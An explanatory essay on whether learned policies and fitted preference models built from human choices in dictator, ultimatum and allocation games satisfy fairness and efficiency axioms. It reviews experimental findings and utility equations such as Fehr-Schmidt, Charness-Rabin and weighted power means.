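# Whether policies learned from human choices satisfy fairness and efficiency axioms

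## What does it mean for a learned policy to satisfy a social choice property?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' separate preferences into one decision. Welfare economics, a closely related field, is the study of which ways of distributing money and goods leave people better or worse off. Both fields state their standards as axioms, which are precise properties that a choice, an allocation or a decision rule either has or lacks. Two examples are that a decision should not leave everyone worse off than necessary and that it should treat people alike whoever they are.

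Economists and computer scientists fit models to the choices people make in laboratory games played for money, and some then train automated decision-makers on those models. The result is a learned policy, a rule that maps situations to decisions and is trained on human choices or on a model of them. Because nobody writes the rule by hand, its properties are usually hard to infer from its design. Researchers must prove them or test for them, and to do that they first need to know which object the property belongs to.

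Three games recur in this research. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case both get nothing. In a public goods game, each member of a group keeps part of an endowment and pays the rest into a common fund, which grows and is then divided equally among the members.

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general version, the investment game. Four players contribute coins to a fund over ten rounds, the fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a redistribution mechanism sets each player's payout based on what everyone had and contributed. Under equal shares, each contributed coin returns 1.6 coins to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. If all four start with ten coins and contribute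 everything, each finishes the round with 16. If nobody contributes, each finishes with 10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the one finishes with 22 and the other three with 12 each.

### Three kinds of fitted object

The simplest model to fit is a model of one person. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) gave 76 Berkeley students 50 dictator problems each and varied the price of giving. In each problem, the student chose a payoff x for herself and a payoff y for the other person within a budget x + py = m, where p is the number of tokens she gives up for each token the other person receives. At p = 1/2, a student who gives up one token hands over two. With 50 choices from each student, the researchers could estimate a separate utility function for each one. Such an estimate is a fitted preference model, a function that scores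 outcomes so that higher scores predict what the person chooses. The students differed widely. Twenty were perfectly selfish, two gave all the tokens to whichever person would receive more, and two behaved as if only the poorer of the pair mattered.

Researchers can also fit one function to everybody's choices. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, did this with choices from 174 Swiss university students, then fitted the same choices by type and by individual. Their model of the group as one representative person implies that this person, when ahead, would pay 33 cents to raise the other player's payoff by a dollar. In their three-type model, roughly 10 percent of the students would, when behind, pay 78 cents to cut the other player's income by a dollar. A pooled model can be far more flexible than the representative-person model. Zhu, Peterson and Enke (2024),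 in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, recruited 4,900 people to play 20 games each and trained a single deep neural network on all their choices.

The reward models that developers use to tune chatbots belong in the same category. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects many people's comparisons between pairs of answers and fits one scoring function to all of them. Developers usually use a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between their scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this is a form of preference aggregation, and that social choice theory largely covers it.

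A policy trained against imitations of people is less directly connected to the human data. Koster's team recorded people playing the investment game and trained neural networks, called virtual players, to imitate how people contribute and vote. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the redistribution mechanism to maximize the votes it won from the virtual players. The people in the original data had played under redistribution mechanisms but had never designed one, so the resulting policy does not imitate anybody, and human behaviour influences it only through the virtual players.

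### Choosers, allocations and rules

Some axioms require only that one chooser's decisions be consistent with each other. Transitivity, the best known, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. For choices from budgets, like those of the Berkeley students, the corresponding condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which holds when some utility function could explain all the choices. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, ran choice experiments on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from the versions tuned for chat and instructions. A chooser with almost any values can be consistent in this sense. A perfectly selfish dictator would satisfy these axioms, and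 so would one who always chose the worst available payoff for the other person.

Other axioms judge the allocation that a choice produces. An allocation is weakly Pareto efficient if no available alternative makes everyone better off. It is strictly Pareto efficient if no available alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off, which is harder to achieve. A responder who turns down two dollars out of ten fails the weak test, since accepting would have given both players more. Now take a dictator who already has the most she can get, and who could raise the other player's payoff from two dollars to five at no cost to herself. If she leaves it at two, she passes the weak test and fails the strict one. Both are Pareto-damaging choices: they leave someone worse off than necessary and bring nobody else any more money. (Whether money is the right measure is a further question, since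 the responder may get some satisfaction from refusing.)

Efficiency leaves open who gets what. A dictator who keeps the whole pie is strictly efficient, and so is one who gives it all away. The criteria that deal with distribution differ in what they compare:

- **Envy-freeness**: nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Each person judges all the shares by their own tastes, so there is no need to compare one person's benefit with another's.
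- **Equitability**: everyone's benefit from their own share is as equal as possible.
- **Maximin**: the outcome is the best available for the worst-off person. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls.

Total welfare, the sum of everyone's benefits, measures efficiency but not how evenly the benefits are distributed. In a two-user example from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023), maximising the total means preferring payoffs of 10 and 0 to payoffs of 4 and 4.

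A rule that turns many people's preferences into one decision also has properties that concern what it would do with different inputs, so no single allocation can reveal them. Anonymity means that if people swap preferences, their results swap in the same way and nothing else changes. In an election, where everyone shares one result, shuffling the ballots among the voters should not change the winner. Neutrality is the equivalent condition for the options. If two candidates' names are swapped on every ballot, they should also be swapped in the result.

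The Pareto principle also has a version for rules. In the form that Ge and colleagues use, if every voter ranks *a* above *b*, the collective ranking must do the same. Their other main axiom is pairwise majority consistency. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the rule must return it, provided the model can express it. A fitted model has a fixed form, so it may be unable to express some rankings. There may also be no ranking that agrees with every majority. For example, if three voters rank the options *a, b, c*; *b, c, a*; and *c, a, b*, majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so the axiom does not apply.

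When a policy acts over time, evaluating it also requires deciding what counts as the outcome. Fan and colleagues describe a policy that, with equal chances, gives either the first user 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The average payoffs are equal, at 0.5 each, but in every run one of the users gets nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore score each run separately, using the geometric mean of the payoffs, and then average the scores. The geometric mean is zero whenever one user gets zero, so a policy that reliably gives both users slightly less than 0.5 scores much higher.

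### Two people, three goods

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), a study of how language models divide resources, gives a small example in which an allocation can meet one criterion and fail another. Two people share three indivisible goods. Person 1 values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. Each person's benefit is the total value they place on the goods they receive, and some goods may go to no one.

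| Criterion | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | goods 1 and 3 | good 2 | 80 and 40 |
| Maximin | good 1 | goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 |
| Equitability | good 3 | good 1 | 35 and 35 |
| Envy-freeness | good 1 | good 2 | 45 and 40 |

Total welfare is highest, at 120, when each good goes to whoever values it more. The maximin allocation has a total of 110 and is the only one that gives both people at least 45. The equitable allocation gives both people equal value, but good 2 goes to waste, and both would be better off under maximin. (Handing out nothing is also equal, at 0 and 0.) In the envy-free allocation, each person prefers their own good to the other's, and good 3 goes to waste. Giving good 3 to person 1 and good 2 to person 2 is also envy-free, but worse for person 1.

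No allocation of all three goods is envy-free. Each person values the full set at 100, so a person is free of envy only with a share worth at least 50 to them. No single good is worth that much to either person, so each would need two goods, and there are only three. In the table's total-welfare allocation, person 2 values her own good at 40 and person 1's pair at 60. In the maximin allocation, person 1 values their own good at 45 and person 2's pair at 55.

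Since both people put a positive value on every good, a strictly Pareto efficient allocation has to hand out all of them. No policy can therefore satisfy both strict Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness on this problem, regardless of training. Weak Pareto efficiency is easier to reconcile with envy-freeness. Benefits of 45 and 40 are weakly efficient because no other allocation makes both people better off. A report that a policy is "inefficient" or "unfair" is therefore not very informative unless it names the axiom.

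### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Researchers usually judge a fitted model by how well it predicts unseen choices. High accuracy is weak evidence that the model satisfies an axiom, partly because accuracy is an average over all cases, whereas an axiom may apply to only a few. Suppose one test problem in a hundred includes an option that is worse for everybody, and that people never choose this option but the model always does. The model's accuracy could still be 99 percent, but its satisfaction degree (the share of applicable sampled cases in which it satisfies the axiom) would be zero.

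In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) trained neural networks on simulated elections and the winners that known voting rules produce. One of the rules was plurality, under which the option with the most first places wins. Plurality is always neutral, meaning that the result doesn't depend on what the options are called. One network reached 95.4% accuracy on plurality, but in 19.5% of elections its result changed when the options were relabelled. The neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test because it tries 50 random relabellings of the options in each election and counts a single mismatch as a failure.

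A policy can also satisfy an axiom but predict people badly. *General Social Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with human answers in six dictator games, each a choice between "Left" and "Right". In one game "Left" is Pareto-dominated, meaning that "Right" is better for someone and worse for nobody, and every person chose "Right". In the other five, people split fairly evenly. Untuned AI agents strongly favoured "Right" in nearly every game. A rule that always chose "Right" would never make the dominated choice, but it would predict people poorly in the other five games.

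A more accurate model of human choices can be more likely to violate an axiom, because people violate axioms themselves. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, who also ran the giving experiment, found in *Pareto Damaging Behaviors* (2005) that nearly a third of allocations made one of the two people worse off without benefiting the other. A model that predicted those choices perfectly would reproduce these wasteful allocations. Similarly, a model has to include people's mistakes to predict well how they play games. The network of Zhu and colleagues predicted people's moves better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour, and a modified version showed that people's ability to respond optimally depends on how complex the game is.

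Whether a policy satisfies an axiom also depends on how the developer turns predictions into decisions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30 percent of people will reject a certain ultimatum offer. A policy that always takes the most likely action never rejects the offer, while one that samples its action from the predicted probabilities rejects it 30 percent of the time. Only the second policy violates weak Pareto efficiency, even though both use the same model with the same accuracy.

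### Where a violation can come from

A learned policy may violate an axiom because the human choices it was trained on violate it. In that case, fitting the data more closely makes the violation worse, and the question becomes whether those choices were wrong.

The form of the model can also explain why a learned policy satisfies or violates a property. A utility function that always puts positive weight on both players' payoffs can never score a Pareto-damaging choice highest, no matter how many such choices are in the data, but a function with a large enough penalty for inequality can score one highest.

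Pooling many people's choices can hide a violation or create one. In the representative-person model of Bruhin and colleagues, the minority who pay to reduce others' income almost disappears, because their behaviour fits the model only as random error. Ge and colleagues prove that when the options' scores must be a linear function of their features, the standard way of fitting the scores can place *b* above *a* even though every voter placed *a* above *b*.

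The remaining possible cause of a violation is the training. The voting networks are useful here because their data came from perfectly anonymous and neutral rules, with no human error, which mostly rules out the other causes. That leaves the network's architecture and the way it learned, which are hard to separate. Hornischer and Terzopoulou built one architecture that averages over the voters, which makes it anonymous however it is trained. Their other two architectures had no such guarantee and often failed the anonymity test. Policies trained against virtual players carry an additional risk. The algorithm rewards whatever wins the virtual players' votes, so the policy may learn to exploit the ways they differ from real people.

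## Do people's own choices in economic games satisfy these properties?

A game can test whether people respect an axiom only if they can violate it. Ordinary dictator games give people little chance to violate efficiency, because every token the dictator gives up goes to the other player at some exchange rate. She can reduce inequality without wasting anything, so her choice doesn't show whether she would accept waste for the sake of equality.

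Fisman and colleagues ran an experiment on Pareto-damaging choices in which making payoffs equal meant wasting tokens. They recruited 58 students and staff at Berkeley and showed each 50 graphs, with the participant's own payoff on one axis and an anonymous person's on the other, both from 0 to 100 tokens. On each graph, the computer drew a random step-shaped region, and the participant could choose any point in it.

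Suppose one corner of the step gives the chooser 80 tokens and the other person 20, and the second corner gives the chooser 30 and the other person 70. The chooser can take either corner, or start from either one and lower one or both payoffs. Only the two corners are strictly efficient. If she wants a smaller gap than 80 and 20, she can cut her own payoff to 50, but the other person still gets 20, so 30 tokens are lost. She can also choose 30 for each of them, although the other person could have had 70 without reducing her own payoff. If she wants a larger gap, she can keep 80 and leave the other person with nothing. These three choices pass the weak test, because no available point is better for both people, but fail the strict one. A point inside the region, such as 10 tokens each, fails both tests.

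### Who makes the wasteful choices

Of the 2,900 choices, 151 (5.2 percent) violated weak efficiency, and five people made 136 of those violations. Fisman and colleagues excluded those five people from the rest of the analysis, along with the few violations by everyone else. This is a sensible way to remove confusion and slips of the mouse, but it also means that a model would be fitted to data with no violations.

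That left 2,636 choices by 53 people, of which 71.1 percent were strictly efficient. The other 762 were Pareto-damaging. In 213 of them, the chooser lost money and the other person gained none, and all 213 reduced inequality. In 513, the other person lost money and the chooser gained none. Of these 513 choices, 424 increased inequality, and 215 gave the chooser the maximum and the other person nothing. The remaining 36 choices were at the inner corner of the step (30 and 20 in the example), where either person could have had more at no cost to the other.

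The percentages that Fisman and colleagues report for each person show how unevenly the damage was spread:

| What the person's choices fit | People | Pareto-damaging choices |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff first, then the other person's | 26 | 16 |
| Weighing both payoffs | 7 | 2 |
| Own payoff only | 7 | 267 |
| Beating the other person | 3 | 148 |
| Some inequality aversion | 10 | 329 |

Of the 53 people, 33 satisfied strict efficiency almost all the time. The other 20 made 744 of the 762 damaging choices, for different reasons. The seven selfish people seem to have been indifferent to the other person's payoff. If they had been trying to come out ahead, the amount they gave would have depended on how unequal the payoffs could become, but it did not. A model that assumed these seven cared even slightly about the other person would predict strictly efficient choices from them and be wrong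 about three-quarters of the time.

One concern about the design is that every participant earned money twice, once as a chooser and once as the recipient of someone else's choice. In *Preferences over Income Distributions*, a survey of such experiments, Engelmann and Strobel (2007) point out that someone who cares about equality but expects others to be selfish might therefore keep more for herself. This could inflate the number of participants who appeared to put their own payoff first. It less obviously explains choices that wasted money.

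### Inequality aversion and its rivals

Economists had often explained Pareto-damaging choices, such as rejecting ultimatum offers, by inequality aversion. Charness and Rabin objected in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002) that the usual games could not test this explanation. A responder who rejects a low offer makes the payoffs more equal, but she also punishes someone who has treated her badly. The usual games also give people no plausible way to increase inequality by wasting money, so any waste looks like inequality aversion.

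Charness and Rabin designed 29 games to separate these motives and collected 1,697 decisions from 467 participants. Pareto-damaging choices were more frequent when they increased inequality than when they reduced it. Few people paid to lower another player's payoff for the sake of equality, and only a minority lowered it when doing so was free. About half accepted a small loss to raise the total payoff, even though this increased inequality. People made more damaging choices after the other player had made a selfish move than when they faced the same options without that move. Charness and Rabin warn against extrapolating too far, partly because their participants made fewer damaging choices than those in earlier experiments.

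Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, studied choices in which the chooser had no behavior by other players to respond to. Economics students in Berlin each chose one of three ways to divide money among three people, and the chooser usually got the same amount whichever division they picked. Thirty students made each of the choices below, with payoffs in German marks.

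| Game | Option | Person 1 | Chooser | Person 3 | Total | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | A | 16 | 8 | 5 | 29 | 70% |
| Envy | B | 13 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 27% |
| Envy | C | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 3% |
| Poor | A | 14 | 4 | 5 | 23 | 60% |
| Poor | B | 11 | 4 | 6 | 21 | 7% |
| Poor | C | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 33% |

In the envy game, most students chose option A, which is better for both of the other people and costs the chooser nothing. The leading theories of inequality aversion predict other choices. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's theory predicts C, because it assumes that people dislike the gap between their own payoff and each other person's, and the sum of those gaps is smallest in C. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's theory predicts B, because it assumes that people want their own share to be close to the average, and in B it is exactly the average.

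Still, 30 percent chose a Pareto-dominated option, probably partly by mistake. In a variant where A was the best option for all three people, including the chooser, 5 of 30 students chose something else and so violated even weak efficiency.

In the poor game, the chooser is the worst-off person under every option, so a concern for the worst-off cannot affect the choice. People had to choose between a higher total and more equality, and more of them chose the higher total. This literature often uses "efficiency" to mean a high total, but all three options are strictly efficient, so a person who chooses a lower total breaks no Pareto axiom. When Engelmann and Strobel pooled their games, the total payoff and the lowest payoff both helped to predict choices, while the two measures of inequality added little.

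Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that Engelmann and Strobel's result depended on who their subjects were. They ran the poor game in Munich, where 58 percent of economics and business students chose the highest total. Among students from other fields, only 25 percent chose the highest total and 54 percent chose the most equal option. The pattern was similar in Zurich, where the non-economists included bank employees without a college education. Women were somewhat more egalitarian than men, and political attitudes made almost no difference.

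Fehr and colleagues also criticized the pooled analysis. Its measures of total payoff, own payoff and inequality overlap so completely that the analyst must omit one, and omitting a different one makes total payoff statistically insignificant. This is a serious problem for the claim that inequality aversion adds nothing. The differences between groups of students are more informative because they are visible in the raw shares. Bolton and Ockenfels also published a comment, and Engelmann and Strobel (2006) replied under their original title.

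The two sides later came closer to agreement. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review by one leading researcher from each camp, concludes that a considerable majority of people are inequality-averse or altruistic rather than predominantly selfish. A model fitted to economics students may therefore put much more weight on the total payoff than one fitted to the general population.

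### Equality, envy and discarded goods

Games in which people divide money cannot test envy-freeness separately from equality. Everyone prefers more money to less, so someone will envy another person's share unless all the shares are equal. Testing the two separately requires games in which people divide goods that recipients value differently.

In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) gave 267 economics and law students in Bonn a questionnaire with up to ten such problems. The students chose the division they considered fairest, usually as an impartial arbiter, and could leave goods undistributed. In the simplest problem, one person values three goods at 49, 46 and 5, and the other values them at 47, 48 and 5. Seventy percent of the students gave each person their favourite good and threw the third away, so the benefits were 49 and 48. Another 23 percent gave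 the third good to the second person, so the benefits were 49 and 53. Discarding the good both avoids envy and makes the benefits nearly equal, so we can't tell from this problem which of the two the students wanted.

Other problems are more revealing. In four of them, each with three recipients, the students could give everyone exactly the same benefit, but another popular division was better for all three:

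| Equal benefits | Chosen by | Better for everyone | Chosen by | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 31, 31 | 16.5% | 32, 33, 32 | 64.4% | 1 |
| 45, 45, 45 | 9.3% | 52, 48, 51 | 50.0% | 4 |
| 43, 43, 43 | 30.0% | 60, 54, 49 | 34.1% | 11 |
| 45, 45, 45 | 32.6% | 48, 60, 52 | 28.1% | 12 |

All the equal divisions violate weak efficiency. When the better division was almost equal, few students insisted on exact equality. When it left a gap of 11 or 12, about a third did, although equality made every recipient worse off. All four of the better divisions are also envy-free, so these students gave up envy-freeness as well as efficiency to get equal benefits. (The division of 32, 33 and 32 still wastes a good, so it isn't strictly efficient.)

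Adding a small amount of money to divide changed some answers. Herreiner and Puppe repeated the problem in the last row with seven units of money to hand out. This time, 32 percent chose the efficient division of the goods and 23 percent chose the equal one. Most of those who chose the efficient division used the money to narrow the gap in benefits. In another problem, most students agreed on who should get which good. Their division gave the three people benefits of 45, 40 and 45, with five units of money left to hand out. Two-thirds of these students gave the money to the person with 40, making everyone equal. Only 15 percent gave it to the person who envied somebody else's good.

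Envy still mattered when equality and efficiency did not determine which division to choose. In one problem, two divisions gave identical benefits of 40, 52 and 52, and 28 percent of the students chose the envy-free one, while 13 percent chose the other. In *Envy Freeness* (2004), which reports bargaining experiments, Herreiner and Puppe also describe envy-freeness as a secondary criterion. Hosseini and Khanna, who later gave the questionnaire's ten problems to language models, report that 43.8 percent of the human answers across those problems were envy-free.

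The questionnaire has two limitations as a source of training data. No recipient received anything, so nobody lost money when a good was wasted. Many students also justified their answers by citing a procedure, most often giving each person the good they value most. Someone who follows this procedure may discard a leftover good without preferring waste. A preference model fitted to such answers would represent the procedure as a preference for certain outcomes, and it could make wrong predictions on problems where the procedure and that preference lead to different choices.

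### Different principles of fairness

Even people who all want to be fair can disagree about what fairness requires. An equal split is an obvious answer when the experimenter gives the players the money, but less obvious when the players have produced it themselves.

Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, gave 96 Norwegian business students 300 kroner each to invest. The computer randomly assigned each student a rate of return, which either doubled or quadrupled the investment. The students then worked in pairs, and each proposed how to divide what the pair had produced. Suppose one student invests 200 kroner and quadruples it to 800, while the other invests 100 and doubles it to 200. Three principles divide the 1,000 kroner differently:

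- **Strict egalitarian**: 500 each, whatever the players did.
- **Libertarian**: 800 and 200, because each player keeps what they produced.
- **Liberal egalitarian**: 667 and 333, in proportion to what each player chose to invest. The rate of return was luck and does not count.

Cappelen and colleagues could not infer the principles directly from the proposals, because most students also favoured themselves. The average offer to the other player was 27 percent of the total, and 31 percent of offers were zero. The researchers therefore fitted a model in which each student holds one of the three principles and gives it more or less weight against their own income. They estimated that 43.5 percent were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. About 35 percent of the students gave fairness so little weight that their best choice was to keep everything,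 and a similar share acted mostly in line with their principle.

The exact percentages depend on the assumption that everyone holds one of these three principles. The evidence that students disagree is stronger, because the model fits clearly worse when any of the three is left out. Cappelen and colleagues also checked whether students adopted whichever principle paid them most. Students asked for 73 percent of the money when the principles disagreed and 71 percent when they all implied an equal split, a difference that could be due to chance.

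All three principles distribute the whole sum, so all are strictly efficient, but they differ on what it means to treat people alike. A liberal egalitarian gives equal shares to two people who invest the same amount, whereas a libertarian gives more to the one with the luckier rate of return. A test of equal treatment therefore has to specify which differences between people may affect the result. Views on which differences should count probably also vary between countries. In *Allocating an indivisible good*, Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007) surveyed students in three countries. Those in Belgium were the most inclined to equalize resources, those in Burkina Faso gave a large weight to innate capacities, and those in Indonesia focused on what people had actually produced.

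### Choosing between games

All these experiments concern single divisions, but Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory*, let people choose the rules they played under. Each participant played two simple two-player games six times each, then picked one to play six more times. The games varied in efficiency, fairness and stability. In an efficient game, the payoffs have a high sum. In a fair game, both players have the same total payoff across all possible outcomes. A stable game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

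Efficiency was by far the most popular feature. When one game had none of the features and the other had only efficiency, 86 percent chose the efficient game. Against the same alternative, 55 percent chose a game that was only fair and 43 percent chose one that was only stable, neither clearly different from 50 percent. When both games were fair or both were stable, and only one was also efficient, more than 80 percent chose the efficient one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that people want fairness once a game is efficient, but the evidence for this is weak. They give the share who preferred the fair version of an efficient game as 72 percent in one passage and 55 percent in another. With 301 choosers spread over 12 pairs of games, only about 25 people judged each pair.

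People may have preferred efficient games out of self-interest, because these games pay more in total and participants had an equal chance of playing either role. A selfish person would also have little interest in fairness between the roles, because the advantage evens out over many rounds. People were also unenthusiastic about stability, even though about 90 percent of the time or more, players in the stable games earned something, compared with roughly half the time in the others. Votes for a rule may therefore be poor evidence of how well a group does under it.

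### How much depends on the options

People respect weak efficiency more reliably than the other Pareto properties, but only in some situations. Fehr and Charness report that many responders in ultimatum games around the world violate it by rejecting uneven offers. Resentment does not explain all violations. Engelmann and Strobel describe an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which the chooser could not move tokens between the players and could only lower what the tokens were worth to both. Of the choosers, 22 percent lowered the value when they held fewer tokens than the other player, compared with 6 percent when they held more and 6 percent when the holdings were equal. The choices made with equal holdings suggest that some of this was error.

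People's generosity also depends on options they don't choose and on where the money came from. In experiments by Nicholas Bardsley, also covered in the survey, some participants could give money to another player, while others could only take money from the other player. People who care only about the final payoffs and would give money in the first game should never take any in the second. Yet the share who gave was clearly larger than the share who refrained from taking. In another experiment, dictators earned the money in a quiz and nobody could link them to their decisions. More than 90 percent of them gave nothing, whereas dictators typically give about 20 percent of the money. A preference model fitted to one set of options may therefore misjudge how people would trade fairness against their own income in another.

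People's choices violate strict efficiency much more often than weak efficiency, mainly when people are indifferent to each other or when equality requires waste. Few people treat envy-freeness as a goal in itself. Choices satisfy the axioms of individual consistency more often. Andreoni and Miller found that for about 98 percent of their subjects, a utility function could explain the subject's choices, though these functions differed widely between subjects.

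Impartiality fails most clearly when the chooser's own money is at stake. The computer in the step-shaped experiment drew its regions at random, so someone who cared equally about both players would have picked each corner about half the time. Of the 1,874 strictly efficient choices, 1,822 were at the corner that was best for the chooser. People took the other corner only about 20 percent of the time even when it would have cost them less than a quarter of what the other person would have gained. The students in Bonn were far more even-handed, and their answers barely changed when Herreiner and Puppe asked them to imagine being one of the recipients, but they had no money to lose. Policies learned from arbiters' choices can therefore be very different from policies learned from players' choices, even if the same people make both.

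## Does the equation chosen for the model settle the answer in advance?

To fit a preference model, a researcher picks an equation with a few unknown numbers, then estimates them from people's choices. The equation limits which preferences the estimates can describe. Suppose a player in a dictator game has ten dollars to divide with another player and gives away five. Two standard equations fit this choice equally well. One implies that she would turn down an outcome that is better for both players, and the other implies that nobody ever would. She has never faced such a choice, so the difference comes entirely from the equations.

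### Penalties for inequality

The best-known equation for inequality aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players, it scores an outcome that pays x to the chooser and y to the other player as

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The envy weight α applies when the chooser is behind, and the guilt weight β applies when she is ahead. With more than two players, the chooser compares herself with each of the others, and the equation averages the penalties. Fehr and Schmidt assume β is at least 0 and less than 1. They also assume β is no larger than α, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They set no upper limit on α.

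If the chooser's payoff stays at 5 while the other player's rises from 0, the score rises by β for each extra dollar until both players have 5, then falls by α for each dollar after that. A chooser with any positive α therefore violates strict Pareto efficiency in some situations, because she would rather the other player didn't get further ahead of her, even when her own payoff would stay the same.

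The chooser can also violate weak efficiency. Suppose she compares (5, 5), where each player gets 5 dollars, with (6, 10), where she gets 6 and the other player gets 10. The first outcome scores 5 and the second scores 6 − 4α, so the model ranks (5, 5) higher whenever α exceeds 1/4, even though both players would get more from (6, 10). More generally, a chooser who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other player more than (1 + α)/α dollars. That threshold is 5 dollars at α = 1/4 and 1.25 dollars at α = 4, a value that Fehr and Schmidt think some people reach.

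The dictator who gave away half of her ten dollars closed the gap by two dollars with each dollar she gave, so the equation can explain her even split only if β is at least 1/2. We learn nothing about α from her choice, because she had no reason to consider falling behind. But the equation assumes that α is at least as large as β, so α must also be at least 1/2. The fitted model therefore predicts that she would choose (5, 5) over (6, 10), and this prediction comes from the assumption about envy.

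The restrictions on β also exclude violations that people commit. Because β is below 1, the score always rises with the chooser's own payoff. Yet in the step-shaped experiment of Fisman and colleagues, 213 choices cost the chooser money and brought the other person nothing. Under the Fehr-Schmidt equation, these choices can only be mistakes. Fehr and Schmidt also rule out negative values of β, which would describe people who enjoy being ahead. They believe such people exist but leave them out because their presence has almost no effect on the outcomes of the paper's games. This simplification is reasonable for predicting how a market or a negotiation will turn out, but poor for measuring waste.

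### Weights that depend on who is ahead

The equation of Charness and Rabin gives the other player's payoff a weight w and the chooser's own payoff the remaining 1 − w:

U = w · y + (1 − w) · x

The weight w equals ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when she is behind. If the other player has misbehaved, w falls by θ. The two-player Fehr-Schmidt equation is the special case in which ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0.

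When nobody has misbehaved, the Pareto properties depend only on ρ and σ. If both lie strictly between 0 and 1, each player's payoff always has a positive weight, so the model satisfies strict efficiency. If either of them equals 0 or 1, the model still satisfies weak efficiency but can be indifferent to one player's gain. For example, ρ = 1 and σ = 0 make the score equal to the lower of the two payoffs, which is the maximin criterion. Outside the range from 0 to 1, some payoff has a negative weight, and the model violates even weak efficiency for some pairs of outcomes. Charness and Rabin name three ranges:

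| Preferences | Range | Weak efficiency | Strict efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0 | Only if both are 0 | No |
| Difference-averse | σ < 0 < ρ < 1 | No | No |
| Social-welfare | 0 < σ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 | Yes | Yes, if ρ < 1 |

In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) report that competitive preferences can explain 60 percent of Charness and Rabin's data, pure self-interest 68 percent, difference aversion 75 percent and social-welfare preferences 97 percent. The last figure is weaker evidence that people respect Pareto efficiency than it looks, because some of these parameter ranges rule out more choices than others. Social-welfare preferences allow almost any positive weight on the other player's payoff, so they exclude little besides Pareto-damaging choices. The 97 percent mainly reflects how rare those choices were in these games.

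The parameter θ can explain a rejected ultimatum offer without inequality aversion. Suppose a responder refuses 2 dollars out of 10. The Fehr-Schmidt equation can explain this only with an α of at least 1/3, so it predicts that she would also choose (5, 5) over (6, 10), with her payoff listed first, even when nobody had wronged her. The Charness-Rabin equation with σ = 0.1 and θ = 0.5 also explains the rejection, because the selfish offer reduces the weight on the proposer's payoff to −0.4. When nobody has wronged her, the weight is 0.1 and she takes (6, 10). Both models fit the rejection, but they make different predictions about whether she would waste money in other situations.

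### Equations that rule out waste

The equations so far describe a player with money at stake. An official or a charity that decides for other people needs a different kind of model, called a social welfare function, which turns everyone's utilities into a single score. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study a family of these functions called weighted power means:

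M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p)

Here u₁ to u_d are the utilities of the d people affected, all of them positive, and the weights w₁ to w_d add up to 1. With equal weights, the power p determines how the function treats inequality:

- **p = 1**: M is the average utility, so it ranks outcomes by total welfare.
- **p = 0**: the formula above is undefined, and M is instead the geometric mean. It ranks outcomes by the Nash product, which is everyone's utilities multiplied together.
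- **p = −∞**: M is the lowest utility, which gives the maximin criterion.

Equal weights make the function anonymous, because swapping two people's utilities only changes the order in which the formula adds them. The score never falls when somebody gains. If p is finite and every weight is positive, any gain raises the score, so the function satisfies strict efficiency. At p = −∞, the score can stay the same when someone other than the worst-off person gains, so the function satisfies only weak efficiency.

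The data can still determine how the function trades total welfare against equality. For example, (6, 6) scores 6 at every value of p. With equal weights, (4, 10) scores 7 at p = 1, about 6.3 at p = 0, about 5.7 at p = −1 and 4 at p = −∞, so the preference switches from (4, 10) to (6, 6) as p falls past about −0.5. Values of p above 1 favour inequality. At p = 2, the function ranks (2, 10) above (6, 6), although both total 12. The family therefore guarantees efficiency and, with equal weights, anonymity, but not concern for the worst-off.

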